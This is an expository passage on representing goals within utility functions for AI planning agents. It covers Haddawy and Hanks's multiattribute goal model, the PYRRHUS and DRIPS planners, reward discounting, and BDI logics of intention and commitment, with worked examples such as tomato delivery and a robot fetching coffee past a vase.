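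Such a scale can still be understood in terms of classical goals. If two tons have a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent chooses as if it had a yes-or-no goal but didn't know how many tons the goal required, and thought there was an even chance that two would be enough. Maximising the value of u is then the same as maximising the probability of delivering enough, provided the requirement doesn't depend on what the agent does.

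The last component, which Haddawy and Hanks call the residual utility, covers resources such as fuel, money and wear on equipment. Their residual is narrower than Wellman and Doyle's, which includes everything the goals leave out. If the designer forgets to list damage to the walls as a goal or a resource, the formula leaves it out.

### Combining the goals

Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the functions for the n goals and U_R the function for resources, each running from 0 at worst to 1 at best. Each has a weight, which is the utility of an outcome that is as good as possible in that respect and as bad as possible in all the others. The utility U of the whole outcome satisfies

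kU + 1 = (k·k₁·U₁ + 1) × … × (k·kₙ·Uₙ + 1) × (k·k_R·U_R + 1).

The constant k is not another choice for the designer, because the weights determine it. An outcome that is best in every respect has a utility of 1, so k must satisfy

k + 1 = (k·k₁ + 1) × … × (k·kₙ + 1) × (k·k_R + 1).

If the weights add up to 1, then k is 0 and the formula becomes a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₙUₙ + k_R·U_R.

The hungry monkey's utilities fit the first form. Divided by 10, they are 0.3 for bananas alone, 0.6 for being unhurt alone, and 1 for both together. The weights, 0.3 and 0.6, add up to 0.9, and the second equation gives k = 5/9. For a monkey with bananas and no injury, the product is (1/6 + 1) × (1/3 + 1) = 14/9, which equals k + 1, so U is 1.

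When the weights add up to less than 1, as they do for the monkey, k is positive and achieving one goal makes the others more valuable. When they add up to more than 1, k is negative and the goals partly replace one another. For example, getting an urgent message to either a manager or her deputy might be worth 0.8, but getting it to both might be worth only 1.

The formula assumes mutual utility independence. This applies to every group of goals as well as to each single goal, so it also restricts how the agent trades goals off against each other. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, keep its battery full and keep the floor clean. It would dirty the floor to save its battery if the parcel still has to go out tomorrow, but not if the parcel has already arrived. Its preferences about the battery and the floor then depend on the parcel, so the formula does not apply.

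Ten goals and a resource term can form 2,046 groups that leave something out, so checking every group would take far too long. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa proved that, when three or more attributes are listed in order, checking each pair of neighbours is enough, which here means ten checks. Haddawy and Hanks concede that even this would be impossible for many problems. In practice, an analyst asks about a few gambles and then asks in general terms whether the answers depend on anything else.

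Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* surveys uses of such methods in important decisions, including medical treatment, personal investment, and the choice of sites for airports and power plants. These cases suggest that analysts can obtain the numbers, although choosing an airport site justifies much more questioning than a robot's errand does.

Every goal with a positive weight in this model also passes Wellman and Doyle's test. Raising the goal's value always raises U when the other goals' values stay fixed, so fully achieving it is better than not doing so, all else being equal. But a strict goal can't always appear by itself in the formula, because it can fail utility independence, as bananas did for the monkey that couldn't eat when it was hurt.

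### Merging conditions that interact

Haddawy and Hanks argue that two goals can be utility independent even when they are hard to achieve together. A model that requires utility-independent goals can therefore include goals that interfere with one another, which planning researchers have spent much of their effort on. If the only road to a depot is muddy, a truck may have no way to be both clean and at the depot by noon. The mud affects the probabilities of the outcomes, but not how much the owner values a clean truck.

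Conditions that do affect one another's value have to go into a single goal, as with a truck that is useful only if it is both loaded and fuelled. The example of the red block shows why the formula requires this. Suppose "B is on a block" and "the block is red" were separate goals. With two goals, the formula multiplies out to

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + k·k₁·k₂·U₁U₂.

A red block without B on it is worth nothing, so k₂ must be 0. The last term is then also 0, so B on a red block is worth only k₁, which is 0.7. No choice of weights can give it the correct value of 1, but a single goal with three cases can.

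Merging also solves the problem of the household that wanted to exchange its fridge. The designer makes the exchange a single goal worth 1 if the new fridge arrives and the old one goes, 0.6 if neither happens, 0.3 if only the new one arrives, and 0 if only the old one goes. A planner can then rank completing half of the exchange below leaving things as they are.

A merged goal, however, saves the designer less work than separate goals do. Five yes-or-no conditions that all interact have 32 combinations, and the designer may have to give each a value. If everything the agent cares about interacts, all of it goes into one goal, and the designer has to write a utility function for whole outcomes. The model therefore helps only to the extent that the agent's preferences can be separated.

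### Four tons of tomatoes

In the 1998 paper's longest example, a truck driver has to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. The deadline is in 240 minutes and the horizon is in 280, so the model uses forty points, one per minute, with minute 1 at the deadline.

Haddawy and Hanks first deal with the limit of four tons. Another ton is worth something if only two have arrived, but nothing if four have, so the value of a late delivery depends on earlier ones. To avoid this, they count only the tons that don't take the total above four. Again, redescribing the outcomes restores an independence that the first description lacked. But a delivery of four tons in minute 1 rules out any further counted tons, so the new description is not an exact framing, and the analyst must avoid asking about impossible combinations.

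The analyst then asks the warehouse's owner two kinds of questions.

1. To find the time weights, the analyst compares a small delivery of 0.1 tons in minute 1, and nothing afterwards, with a gamble. The gamble gives 0.1 tons in every one of the forty minutes with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The owner says that she is indifferent when p is 2/41, so the weight of minute 1 is 2/41. Her answers for other minutes lie on a straight line, which gives minute t a weight of (41 − t)/820.
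2. To find the value of different amounts, the analyst asks what certain delivery at the deadline would be as good as an even chance of four tons or none. She says two tons. She also says that one ton is as good as an even chance of two tons or none. Her value for tomatoes therefore rises in proportion to their weight. On the scale set by the first question, x tons have a value of 10x.

Delivering x tons in minute t is therefore worth 10x(41 − t)/820. The paper uses this formula to compare two plans that each deliver two tons in total.

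| Plan | Possible result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ton in minute 1, one in minute 2 | 0.5 | 39.5/41 |
| 1 | Two tons in minute 1 | 0.5 | 40/41 |
| 2 | Two tons in minute 2 | 0.6 | 39/41 |
| 2 | Two tons in minute 1 | 0.4 | 40/41 |

The expected utility of Plan 1 is 0.5 × 39.5/41 + 0.5 × 40/41 = 39.75/41. For Plan 2 it is 0.6 × 39/41 + 0.4 × 40/41 = 39.4/41. Plan 1 is slightly better because it delivers more of the tomatoes at the deadline, 1.5 tons on average compared with 0.8. A classical planner with the goal "four tons by the deadline" could not have chosen between them, since both plans are certain to fail.

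The paper then adds a residual utility for fuel, with a weight of 0.02. This function falls from 1 to 0 as fuel use rises from nothing to ten gallons, so burning ten gallons lowers the overall utility by 0.02. Delaying one ton by a minute lowers it by 10/820, or about 0.012. The owner would therefore burn all ten gallons to get one ton to the warehouse two minutes earlier. A designer who picked 0.02 because it looked small enough could learn from this calculation that fuel hardly counts.

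### Discarding unfinished plans

A planner saves the most work if it can reject a plan before completing it. Haddawy and Hanks show that, for a single goal, two probabilities can be enough to do this. Suppose the goal is to stack block A on B and B on C, and that having only B on C is worth half as much. Ten points in time, from the deadline onwards, each have a weight of 0.1. One unfinished plan has a probability of at least α of getting B onto C by the deadline and keeping it there. Another has a probability of 0.9 of leaving B off C for the first eight of those points.

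1. The first plan is worth at least 0.5α, because B on C is worth 0.5 at every point.
2. The second plan does best if it completes the stack straight after the eighth point in the cases where it is late, and by the deadline in all other cases. It is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.
3. If α is above 0.56, the first plan is better however the planner completes the two plans, so the planner can discard the second.

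This refines the 1990 bounds, which now apply within one goal, whose degrees of success the designer has already specified. If there are other goals, the planner has to show that the first plan is at least as good on each of them, or combine the bounds using the weights.

Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, used this kind of reasoning in a program called PYRRHUS. For each goal, the designer supplies the condition to achieve, a number for its importance, and a function that stays at 1 until the deadline and never rises afterwards. PYRRHUS works backwards from the goal to find useful actions, as a classical planner does. It also calculates the highest utility any completion of an unfinished plan could have, based on the earliest time the plan could succeed and the fewest resources it could use.

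For example, suppose a delivery adds 10 to utility, each hour of delay subtracts 1, and each litre of fuel subtracts 0.1. The planner has found a complete plan that arrives an hour late and uses 20 litres, for a utility of 7. An unfinished plan includes a detour that makes it at least three hours late and uses at least five litres. Its utility cannot exceed 6.5, so the planner discards it and every plan that extends it.

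Haddawy and Hanks report tests of PYRRHUS on 13 cargo-delivery problems. The experimenters varied the problems by changing the deadlines, costs and weights, and wrote six rules for guiding the search. These rules let a classical planner solve all 13 problems efficiently. They also helped PYRRHUS find the best plan, and generally saved it more time than they saved the classical planner. The rules quickly led PYRRHUS to a plan that achieved the goal, and PYRRHUS could then use that plan's utility to reject others.

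Finding the best plan was sometimes easier than finding any plan that achieved the goal, namely when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it. It was consistently harder when the deadline was so late that every minimal plan met it. A likely reason is that each extra minute lowers a late plan's utility, so the upper bounds separate good plans from bad ones. With a late deadline, many plans tie on time, and the planner can distinguish them only by their costs.

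PYRRHUS assumes that the initial state and the effects of every action are known. *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin, 2013) describes DRIPS, a planner from the mid-1990s that allows for uncertainty. DRIPS starts with vague plans, such as "make one delivery", and calculates an interval that contains the expected utility of every specific plan that fits the description. If the top of one interval is below the bottom of another, DRIPS discards the plan with the lower interval and all its versions. Otherwise it makes one of the plans more specific, which narrows the interval, and compares again.

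In the tomato problem, the driver can take either of two roads to the farm. One is shorter but has a 0.2 chance of delays from construction. She can then use an open or a closed truck, and drive to the warehouse through the mountains or the valley. The mountain road is quicker, but its bumps crush a fifth of the tomatoes in an open truck. In the valley, the sun may spoil a tenth of them. She can make zero, one or two deliveries, which gives 1 + 8 + 32 = 41 plans.

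A single delivery brings at most two tons, so its utility is at most 40/41 + 0.02, which is just under 1. Once the planner has established that a two-delivery plan has a utility above 1, it can reject all eight single-delivery plans together. DRIPS calculated the expected utility of only 12 plans before it found the best one, which uses the shorter road to the farm and makes two trips through the mountains in the closed truck.

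Some plans can be eliminated without numerical utilities. In the closed truck, the mountain road takes 60 minutes and two gallons, while the valley road takes 70 minutes and three gallons, and both deliver the same tomatoes. Since the owner prefers earlier deliveries and lower fuel use whatever else happens, the valley road is worse. Haddawy and Hanks use this reasoning to reduce the 41 plans to 13 before DRIPS starts.

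DRIPS did better on a larger problem, choosing tests and treatment for patients who might have a blood clot in the leg. This problem had more than 6,000 plans, with up to four tests and waiting periods between them. DRIPS eliminated 89% of the plans without evaluating them individually, compared with 71% in the tomato problem, and significantly outperformed a standard method that also used bounds.

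But the medical result shows little about goals. The utility function there was a sum of the costs of tests, treatment and the patient's final condition, and Haddawy and colleagues place no restriction on the form of utility function DRIPS can use. Most of the saving came from grouping similar actions. Separating goals from resources can still help DRIPS choose which vague action to make specific first. For example, if the possible tests cost between $120 and $300, choosing a test can change the cost part of the utility by up to $180, and the planner can compare this with the effect of making another action specific.

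PYRRHUS provides better evidence than DRIPS that goals are useful in a utility function, because it uses them to find actions as well as to evaluate plans. However, it handles only problems without uncertainty, while DRIPS chooses among plans from a network the user has supplied. Neither program builds plans backwards from goals in an uncertain world, which is the case that most needs both goals and utilities. Haddawy and Hanks describe the evidence as preliminary.

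### Choosing which goals to pursue

*Complex & Conflicting Goals*, a slide from a planning tutorial, lists PYRRHUS among methods for goals that "admit degrees of satisfaction", such as getting rich. Partial-satisfaction planning uses a simpler version of this idea. Each goal has a value, each action has a cost, and the planner may leave some goals unachieved. The planner looks for the plan with the greatest net benefit, which is the total value of the goals achieved minus the total cost of the actions.

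Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that can collect mail, fetch coffee and tidy a laboratory. Suppose mail is worth 6 and coffee is worth 5, both are at the far end of the building, and the trip reduces utility by 8. Collecting only the mail gives a net utility of −2 and fetching only the coffee gives −3, but doing both in one trip gives 3. The goals are utility independent, so their values add up, but the planner still cannot consider them one at a time because the same trip can serve both.

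A designer can turn this back into a problem of achieving every goal at the lowest cost. For each optional goal, she adds a condition that the goal is "settled", which the planner can meet either by achieving the goal at no extra cost or by giving it up at a cost equal to its value. Staying put now costs 6 + 5 = 11, because it gives up both goals, while the trip costs 8, so the cheapest plan is again to make the trip. A classical planner that takes account of costs can therefore handle optional goals, provided that each has a fixed value and the robot either achieves it or doesn't.

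### Goals as rewards

Another way to build a goal into a measure of success is to reward the agent for reaching certain states. In a Markov decision process, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state, and it may receive a reward at each step. Boutilier and colleagues show that most planning models in artificial intelligence, including the classical one, are special cases of the Markov decision process. *Planning with Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* uses rewards to express goals of achievement and maintenance, as well as combinations of goals with different priorities.

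A reward for a single state or step cannot directly express a goal that depends on the whole history. For example, whether another ton of tomatoes is worth anything depends on how many tons have already arrived. The designer can solve this by recording the relevant history in the state, but the number of states grows quickly. A delivery problem with 1,000 states has 280,000 if each state also records the current minute out of 280, and more than 11 million if it also records the tons delivered so far, from zero to four in steps of a tenth. Haddawy and Hanks offer their model as an alternative for problems where most of the value comes from achieving a goal.

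Reinforcement learning programs use rewards to learn which actions to take. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the program receives a goal as an input along with the current state, and in the simplest case gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. After training, a user can give the same program many different goals. Because the goal is an input, training can also use failed attempts. If the program tries to reach one room but ends up in another, the training procedure can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the second room.

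This simple reward treats a goal as classical planning does, as either reached or not. A robot gets the same reward whether it knocks over a vase on the way or goes around it, unless the designer adds something like the residual utility. Designers usually also add a discount factor, a fixed number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step before it arrives. Discounting keeps the total reward finite when the agent may go on receiving rewards for ever, but it changes what "reach the goal" means, as a choice between two plans shows.

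| Plan | Value without discounting | Value at discount 0.9 | Value at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success at step 1, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Certain success at step 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Without discounting, the value of a plan is its probability of success, so the agent chooses the certain plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the utility function no longer has just two values, because an early success is worth more than a late one, and the agent prefers the coin toss. It would choose the certain plan only if that plan succeeded by step 7, or by step 69 with a discount factor of 0.99.

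A discount of 0.9 has the same effect on these choices as a 10% chance, at each step, that the attempt ends before the reward arrives. If the robot's battery does fail that often, the coin toss is the better way to reach the goal. If nothing will end the attempt early and the user doesn't mind waiting, the agent is taking a 50% risk of failure to save nine steps for no benefit.

Haddawy and Hanks note that their framework has no analogue of a discount factor. A designer could get the same choice between these two plans by using time weights that fall by a tenth at every step, but she would have to choose those weights for this particular goal by asking how much worse a late success is. If the user is equally happy with success at any time up to step 10, the weights stay constant through step 10, and the certain plan scores 1 against the other plan's 0.5.

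Another common reward function subtracts 1 point for every step until the attempt ends. This can make matters worse if failure also ends the attempt. The risky plan then loses 1 point whether or not it succeeds, and the certain plan loses 10, so the agent would choose the risky plan even if it had no chance of success. To prevent this, the designer has to add a penalty for failing. The risky plan fails half the time, so it loses 1 point plus half the penalty on average, and the agent will choose the certain plan only if the penalty is more than 18. To set the penalty, the designer must decide how many steps a success is worth, which is the same kind of judgement as the owner's trade-off between fuel and late tomatoes.

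## Goals as a basic attitude of the agent

Haddawy and Hanks begin with a list of goals, but the list still has to fit somebody's preferences. A stronger view treats having a goal as a basic attitude, like belief, that need not be defined in terms of preferences. On this view, a robot could have the goal of delivering a parcel even if it had never ranked any outcomes. Logicians developed the idea around 1990, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions play a part in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot.

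### Goals as what holds in every chosen world

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes an agent's attitudes using sets of possible worlds, where a world is a complete course of events, past and future. One set, B, contains every world consistent with the agent's beliefs. Another, G, contains the worlds the agent has chosen, all of which must be in B. The agent believes p if p is true in all the worlds in B, and has p as a goal if p is true in all the worlds in G.

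If the parcel robot has chosen only worlds in which the parcel arrives, then the parcel's arrival is a goal. The chosen worlds may differ in every other way, and the theory doesn't rank them against each other or against the worlds the robot rejected.

A goal of this kind could disappear a moment later, so Cohen and Levesque add commitment. A 1994 survey page, *Cohen and Levesque*, summarises their definition of a persistent goal in two conditions:

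1. The agent has the goal that p will become true, and believes that p is not true now.
2. The agent keeps this goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p never will be.

Under this account, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing that action directly after believing that it was about to do it. So if a monkey intends to push a box under the bananas but trips and knocks it there, it has not carried out its intention.

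Because of the first condition, a monkey that knows it is unhurt has no persistent goal of being unhurt, although it still prefers being unhurt, all else being equal. Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that, under this condition, an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed, since it believes the action is already done. A robot that has rung a doorbell could not intend to ring it again.

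### The dentist

A patient wants a filling and believes that fillings always hurt. If her goals are whatever holds in all her chosen worlds, pain seems to be one of them:

1. She gets a filling in every world in G.
2. She believes that fillings always hurt, so this is true in every world in B.
3. Every world in G is also in B, so fillings hurt in every world in G.
4. She is therefore in pain in every world in G, which makes pain a goal.

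The same reasoning turns everything she believes into a goal, including that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Cohen and Levesque reply that pain need not be a persistent goal. If the patient hears of a good anaesthetic, she can stop aiming at pain without believing either that she has already suffered it or that she never will. She isn't committed to the pain, so she doesn't intend it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that pain remains a persistent goal for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt.

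Rao and Georgeff change the relation between the set of belief worlds and the set of goal worlds. In their logic, a world is a tree with one past and a branching future, and the branches represent the agent's choices. They require every belief world to have a sub-world, which is the same tree with some branches removed, among the goal worlds. This ensures that the agent believes it has some way to achieve its goals. But they also allow goal worlds that correspond to no belief world.

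The patient believes she is in a world with two branches, one where she has a filling and pain and one where she has neither. One of her goal worlds keeps only the first branch. Another can be a world where the filling is painless. She gets a filling in both goal worlds but feels pain in only one, so the filling is a goal but the pain is not. She still believes that the filling will hurt, and can use this belief when deciding whether to bring a painkiller.

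This makes it possible for the patient to want the filling without wanting the pain, but doesn't guarantee it. If the filling hurts in all her goal worlds, pain is still a goal. It also remains true that if she has both p and "p implies q" as goals, she has q as a goal. Every logical truth is a goal too, as it was a desire in the logic of relative desire. But Rao and Georgeff's logic has no separate class of strict goals that would exclude such cases.

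The all-else-equal definition avoids the problem because it doesn't ask what will accompany the filling. The patient's utilities might be as follows.

| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | 10 | 6 |
| No filling | 4 | 0 |

Having a filling is a strict goal, since 10 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 0. Avoiding pain is also a strict goal, since 10 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 0. Her belief that fillings hurt affects only the probabilities. She expects 6 if she goes to the dentist and 4 if she stays at home, so she goes and accepts the pain.

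But this answer also relies on the possibility of a painless filling. If the only outcomes were "filling and pain" and "no filling and no pain", then "I have a filling" and "I am in pain" would be the same set of outcomes, and therefore the same proposition, so neither could be a goal without the other. Both approaches separate an aim from its side effects by considering a case that the patient believes will never happen, so a designer who deletes such cases to save memory may also lose the distinction.

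The two approaches differ more sharply over whether the parts of a goal are also goals. If "the new fridge arrives and the old one goes" is true in every chosen world, then so is each half, which makes each half a goal. On the all-else-equal definition, neither half is a goal for the household that would rather keep its old fridge than have two.

### How long to keep an intention

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, goals and time. Rao and Georgeff instead treat intention as a third basic attitude, with its own set of worlds. A goal world leaves out the branches the agent doesn't want, and an intention world leaves out the branches it won't pursue. This lets Rao and Georgeff vary how long an agent keeps its intentions without changing the definition of intention.

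| Type of commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

In symbols, the rule for a single-minded agent is

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) or not BEL(optional ◇p))].

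Here ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one.

Suppose the robot is halfway down the corridor when the recipient decides she no longer needs the parcel. A single-minded robot keeps going, because it can still deliver the parcel. An open-minded robot can turn back if it no longer has delivery as a goal. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen to achieve them.

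Two robots could have the same preferences and beliefs about the corridor and still differ in this way, so a preference order leaves out something about how an agent behaves over time. It also doesn't specify when the agent acts. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that an agent which intends to perform a basic action now will attempt it, though the attempt may fail. Another axiom requires the agent to give up each intention eventually, which rules out putting one off forever.

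Under these axioms, a blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes that it has succeeded, and it must eventually give up every intention. So it will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, even if the parcel is still in its hands. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff concede that the proof never uses the axiom linking intention to action, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They prove a more useful result for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and, while performing them, doesn't stop believing that success is possible. Even this result assumes "a world free of surprises", a condition that few robots' environments meet.

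### A state to reach and a set of plans

Programs built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI systems) often left out the part of a goal that these logics describe and treated a goal as an event that triggers a plan. This lets a program react quickly, but without a record of what the plan is meant to achieve, it cannot check whether it has achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible or whether two goals interfere.

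In 2002, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, combined the two aspects in a single instruction, Goal(s, P, f). Here s is the state to reach, P is a set of plans for reaching it, and f is a condition for giving up. Each plan comes with a condition under which the agent may use it. The instruction works as follows:

1. If s or f is already true, stop.
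2. Otherwise, choose any plan in P whose condition is true, and start it.
3. If s or f becomes true along the way, abandon the plan. The goal has succeeded if s is true and failed if f is true.
4. If the plan ends and neither is true, return to step 2.

Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. Once the cat is on the chair, somebody moves the chair out of range of the table. The plan has failed, but the cat still has its goal, so it sets off for the table by way of a shelf. It finds food on the shelf and eats there instead of finishing its new plan. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its first plan but would still have had to look for food.

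The choice of f determines how stubborn the agent is. In the example, f is true when there is no food anywhere, so a cat that sees food it can't reach behind glass would keep trying forever. Winikoff and colleagues suggest a default under which f becomes true when the goal is impossible, but the agent must then be able to recognise this.

### No second best

Like a classical goal, this instruction does not help the agent choose between two plans that could both work, so at step 2 the cat may take a safe route or a dangerous one. It also does not rank the other outcomes when the agent cannot achieve the goal. A robot that drops its goal of delivering by noon has no reason to prefer arriving five minutes late to never arriving, unless the designer has given it a second goal for that case.

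Conflicting goals raise the same difficulty. Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent, so if the robot believes that every route which delivers the parcel empties the battery, it cannot aim at both a delivered parcel and a full battery. It has to give up one, and the logic doesn't determine which. Winikoff and colleagues want the agent to resolve conflicts in favour of the more important goal, which requires a ranking of goals. They also describe a language called GOAL, which lets an agent have both p and not-p as goals because it could achieve them at different times. For the same reason, having a and b as separate goals doesn't imply having "a and b" as a goal.

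Defenders of commitment can reply that a complete ranking doesn't help much if the agent has no time to consult it. Bratman argues that deliberation takes time and other resources, and that an agent that settles on an intention in advance can benefit later from the thinking it does now. Intentions also help with coordination. If the robot is going to deliver at noon, the recipient can arrange to be there, and the robot can plan its afternoon on the assumption that it will start from her door.

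Suppose comparing all the routes again uses battery power worth 0.02 to the robot. If there is a 0.05 chance of finding a route that is better by 0.1, the expected gain is only 0.005, so the robot should keep going. If the robot learns that the corridor may be blocked, and that chance rises to 0.5, the expected gain is 0.05 and it should reconsider.

This is a good defence of commitment, but the calculation uses utilities. It shows that a robot may do well to keep an intention without checking it against its preferences at every step, but not that a designer can decide how firmly the robot should keep its intentions without knowing how bad delays, failures and missed opportunities would be. A goal can therefore be basic in the way a program runs even if the program's designer had to justify the goal by preferences.

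### Joining goals to preferences

One way to connect the two theories is to select goals from a wider set of preferences. Winikoff and colleagues describe a 1995 logic by van Linder and others in which an agent's preferences persist, and its goals are the preferences it has not yet satisfied but could. The monkey would then prefer to be unhurt even while it is unhurt, but would have this as a goal only if it got hurt and could recover. This separates what is desirable from what remains to be done, but an agent with several unsatisfied preferences still needs a way to choose among them.

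Rao and Georgeff point out a closer connection between their worlds and decision trees. A branch at a chance node corresponds to a belief world, and a branch at a decision node corresponds to a choice within a world. Mehdi Dastani, Joris Hulstijn and Leendert van der Torre make a broader comparison in *How to Decide What to Do?* (2005). They match beliefs with probabilities, since both represent information, and goals and desires with utilities, since all represent motivation.

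The correspondence suggests a simple way to combine the theories. A designer could give each belief world a probability and each branch a utility, and have the robot keep only the branches that belong to the plan with the highest expected utility. For the parcel robot, that plan is to take the corridor. But if the worlds that remain are its goal worlds, a full battery would be a goal, because the battery ends full in all of them. Oddly, delivering the parcel would not be a goal, because the parcel arrives only in worlds with a total probability of one half.

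The dentist's patient raises the same problem for this scheme, since pain is certain if she takes the best action. So expected utility can select the plan, but the designer has to record separately what the plan is for. Winikoff and colleagues' instruction records this in s, and a designer could use expected utility at step 2 to choose among the plans in P.

More recent work has mostly added specific criteria for choosing between goals. In *Towards Quantifying the Completeness of BDI Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2014) sketch a way to measure an agent's progress on each goal from the resources it has used and the effects it has brought about. They propose this measure as one factor in choosing between conflicting intentions. This is sensible because a nearly finished task usually takes little more work to complete, but it can't be the only factor, or a robot would complete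 a nearly finished trivial errand before starting an urgent one.

The agent can also suspend a goal instead of pursuing or dropping it. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* gives exact rules for suspending and aborting goals, including both goals to achieve a condition and goals to monitor one. A robot with a low battery could suspend its delivery, recharge and then resume. The robot decides whether to suspend the goal, and the rules determine what then happens to the goal and its plans.

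Other researchers have ranked goals by priority. Given such a ranking, an optimising agent switches whenever a conflicting goal of higher priority becomes achievable, while a committed agent finishes what it has started. The ranking alone isn't enough to decide which policy is better, because that depends on how much more the new goal is worth and how much the agent loses by switching.

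## The two accounts applied to the same artificial agent

A designer could give the same robot a list of all-else-equal goals or a goal-structured utility function. Every goal with a positive weight in Haddawy and Hanks's formula passes Wellman and Doyle's test. The formula shows why, but some sets of all-else-equal goals do not fit it.

### From weights to goals

Take one goal i in the formula, and let M be the product of the factors for all the other goals and for resources. The formula then becomes

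kU + 1 = (k·kᵢ·Uᵢ + 1) × M.

If the robot goes from complete failure at this goal to complete success with everything else fixed, Uᵢ rises from 0 to 1 and M does not change. The left side rises by k·kᵢ·M, so U rises by kᵢ·M. The weight kᵢ and M are both positive. If k is positive or zero, every factor in M is at least 1. If k is negative and every weight is below 1, k lies between −1 and 0, so every factor stays above 0. Success is therefore strictly better than failure whatever else is true, which makes it a strict goal.

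A goal that can be met to different degrees gives several all-else-equal goals. If more tomatoes are always better, "at least two tons arrive" and "at least three tons arrive" both pass the test. But we can't tell from these statements how much the third ton is worth.

### Three goals that do not fit the formula

We can also start from the agent's utilities and fit the formula to them if there are only two yes-or-no goals, nothing else is at stake, and the agent is never indifferent to either goal. Any four utilities that meet these conditions fit the formula, as the hungry monkey's did. With a third goal, the utilities may not fit.

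Suppose a robot can bring its owner coffee and an umbrella before she walks to work. She would also like the weather to be dry. Her utilities are as follows.

| | Coffee and umbrella | Coffee only | Umbrella only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Rain | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Coffee is a strict goal, because 10 is more than 7, 8 is more than 5, 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The umbrella is a strict goal by the same kind of comparison. Dry weather is also a strict goal, because every figure in the top row is higher than the one below it.

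But the owner prefers coffee alone to the umbrella alone when it is dry (8 against 7), and the reverse when it rains (1 against 3). Mutual utility independence requires her to rank these two options the same way whatever the weather, so the formula cannot represent her preferences. Rescaling the utilities would not help, because the ranking would still reverse.

We can see what goes wrong by writing her utility as a sum. If c, m and d are 1 when she has coffee, has the umbrella and stays dry on her walk because there is no rain, and 0 otherwise, then

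u = c + 3m + 5d + 2cd − md.

Dry weather makes coffee more valuable and the umbrella less valuable. In Haddawy and Hanks's formula, a single constant k controls every such interaction, so all the interactions must go in the same direction. With the utilities divided by 10, k would have to be 4 for coffee and dry weather, −2/3 for the umbrella and dry weather, and 0 for coffee and the umbrella.

A designer who used the formula anyway would get some choices wrong. Suppose the robot can carry only one thing and the chance of rain is 0.3. The owner's expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 if the robot always brings coffee and 5.8 if it always brings the umbrella. A robot that checked the weather first could achieve 6.5, but under the formula it has no reason to check. The designer can fix this by merging all three conditions into one goal with eight cases, but must then find six values between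 the best and the worst instead of three weights.

The list of all-else-equal goals doesn't need this correction, because all three statements are true. But the list doesn't determine what the robot should carry in either kind of weather.

### The loaded and fuelled truck

The two accounts also disagree about what counts as a goal. Haddawy and Hanks, for example, assign a value of 1 if a truck is both loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., and 0 otherwise.

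For Wellman and Doyle, "the truck is loaded" is a strict goal, because loading helps if the truck has fuel and makes no difference if it doesn't. For Haddawy and Hanks, it can only be one component of a single goal, because, like the colour of the red block, it is worth nothing by itself.

Wellman and Doyle do prove that if "loaded" is a goal, then "loaded and fuelled" is also a goal in a framing whose other attributes are "fuelled" and "neither loaded nor fuelled", possibly among others. In this framing, two trucks that differ only in whether they are "loaded and fuelled" must both have fuel, so the test for that goal repeats a comparison that "loaded" has already passed.

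The difference between the accounts matters when loading takes effort. If that effort lowers utility by 0.1 and there is only a 0.05 chance of getting fuel by 7 a.m., loading isn't worth doing. A planner given only the strict goal "loaded" cannot work this out, but Haddawy and Hanks's planner can. Their planner also loses little by treating "loaded" as a component of "loaded and fuelled", because it can still work backwards from "loaded" to find the action of loading.

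### Coffee and the vase

In both examples the designer knew what the owner cared about. Suppose instead that a designer tells a robot to fetch coffee and forgets that a vase stands beside the shorter route. Coffee is worth 10, and each second of delay subtracts 0.1. The owner loses v if the vase breaks.

| Route | Time | Chance that the vase breaks | Utility without the vase | Utility with the vase |
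|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vase | 20 seconds | 0.3 | 8 | 8 − 0.3v |
| Around it | 30 seconds | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A utility function defined only over coffee and time assigns the same value to any two outcomes that match in those respects, even if the vase is broken in one of them. It therefore implies that the owner is indifferent to the vase, so the robot takes the shorter route. Haddawy and Hanks explicitly assume that the listed goals and resources fully specify the person's preferences, but that assumption is false here because the owner also cares about the vase.

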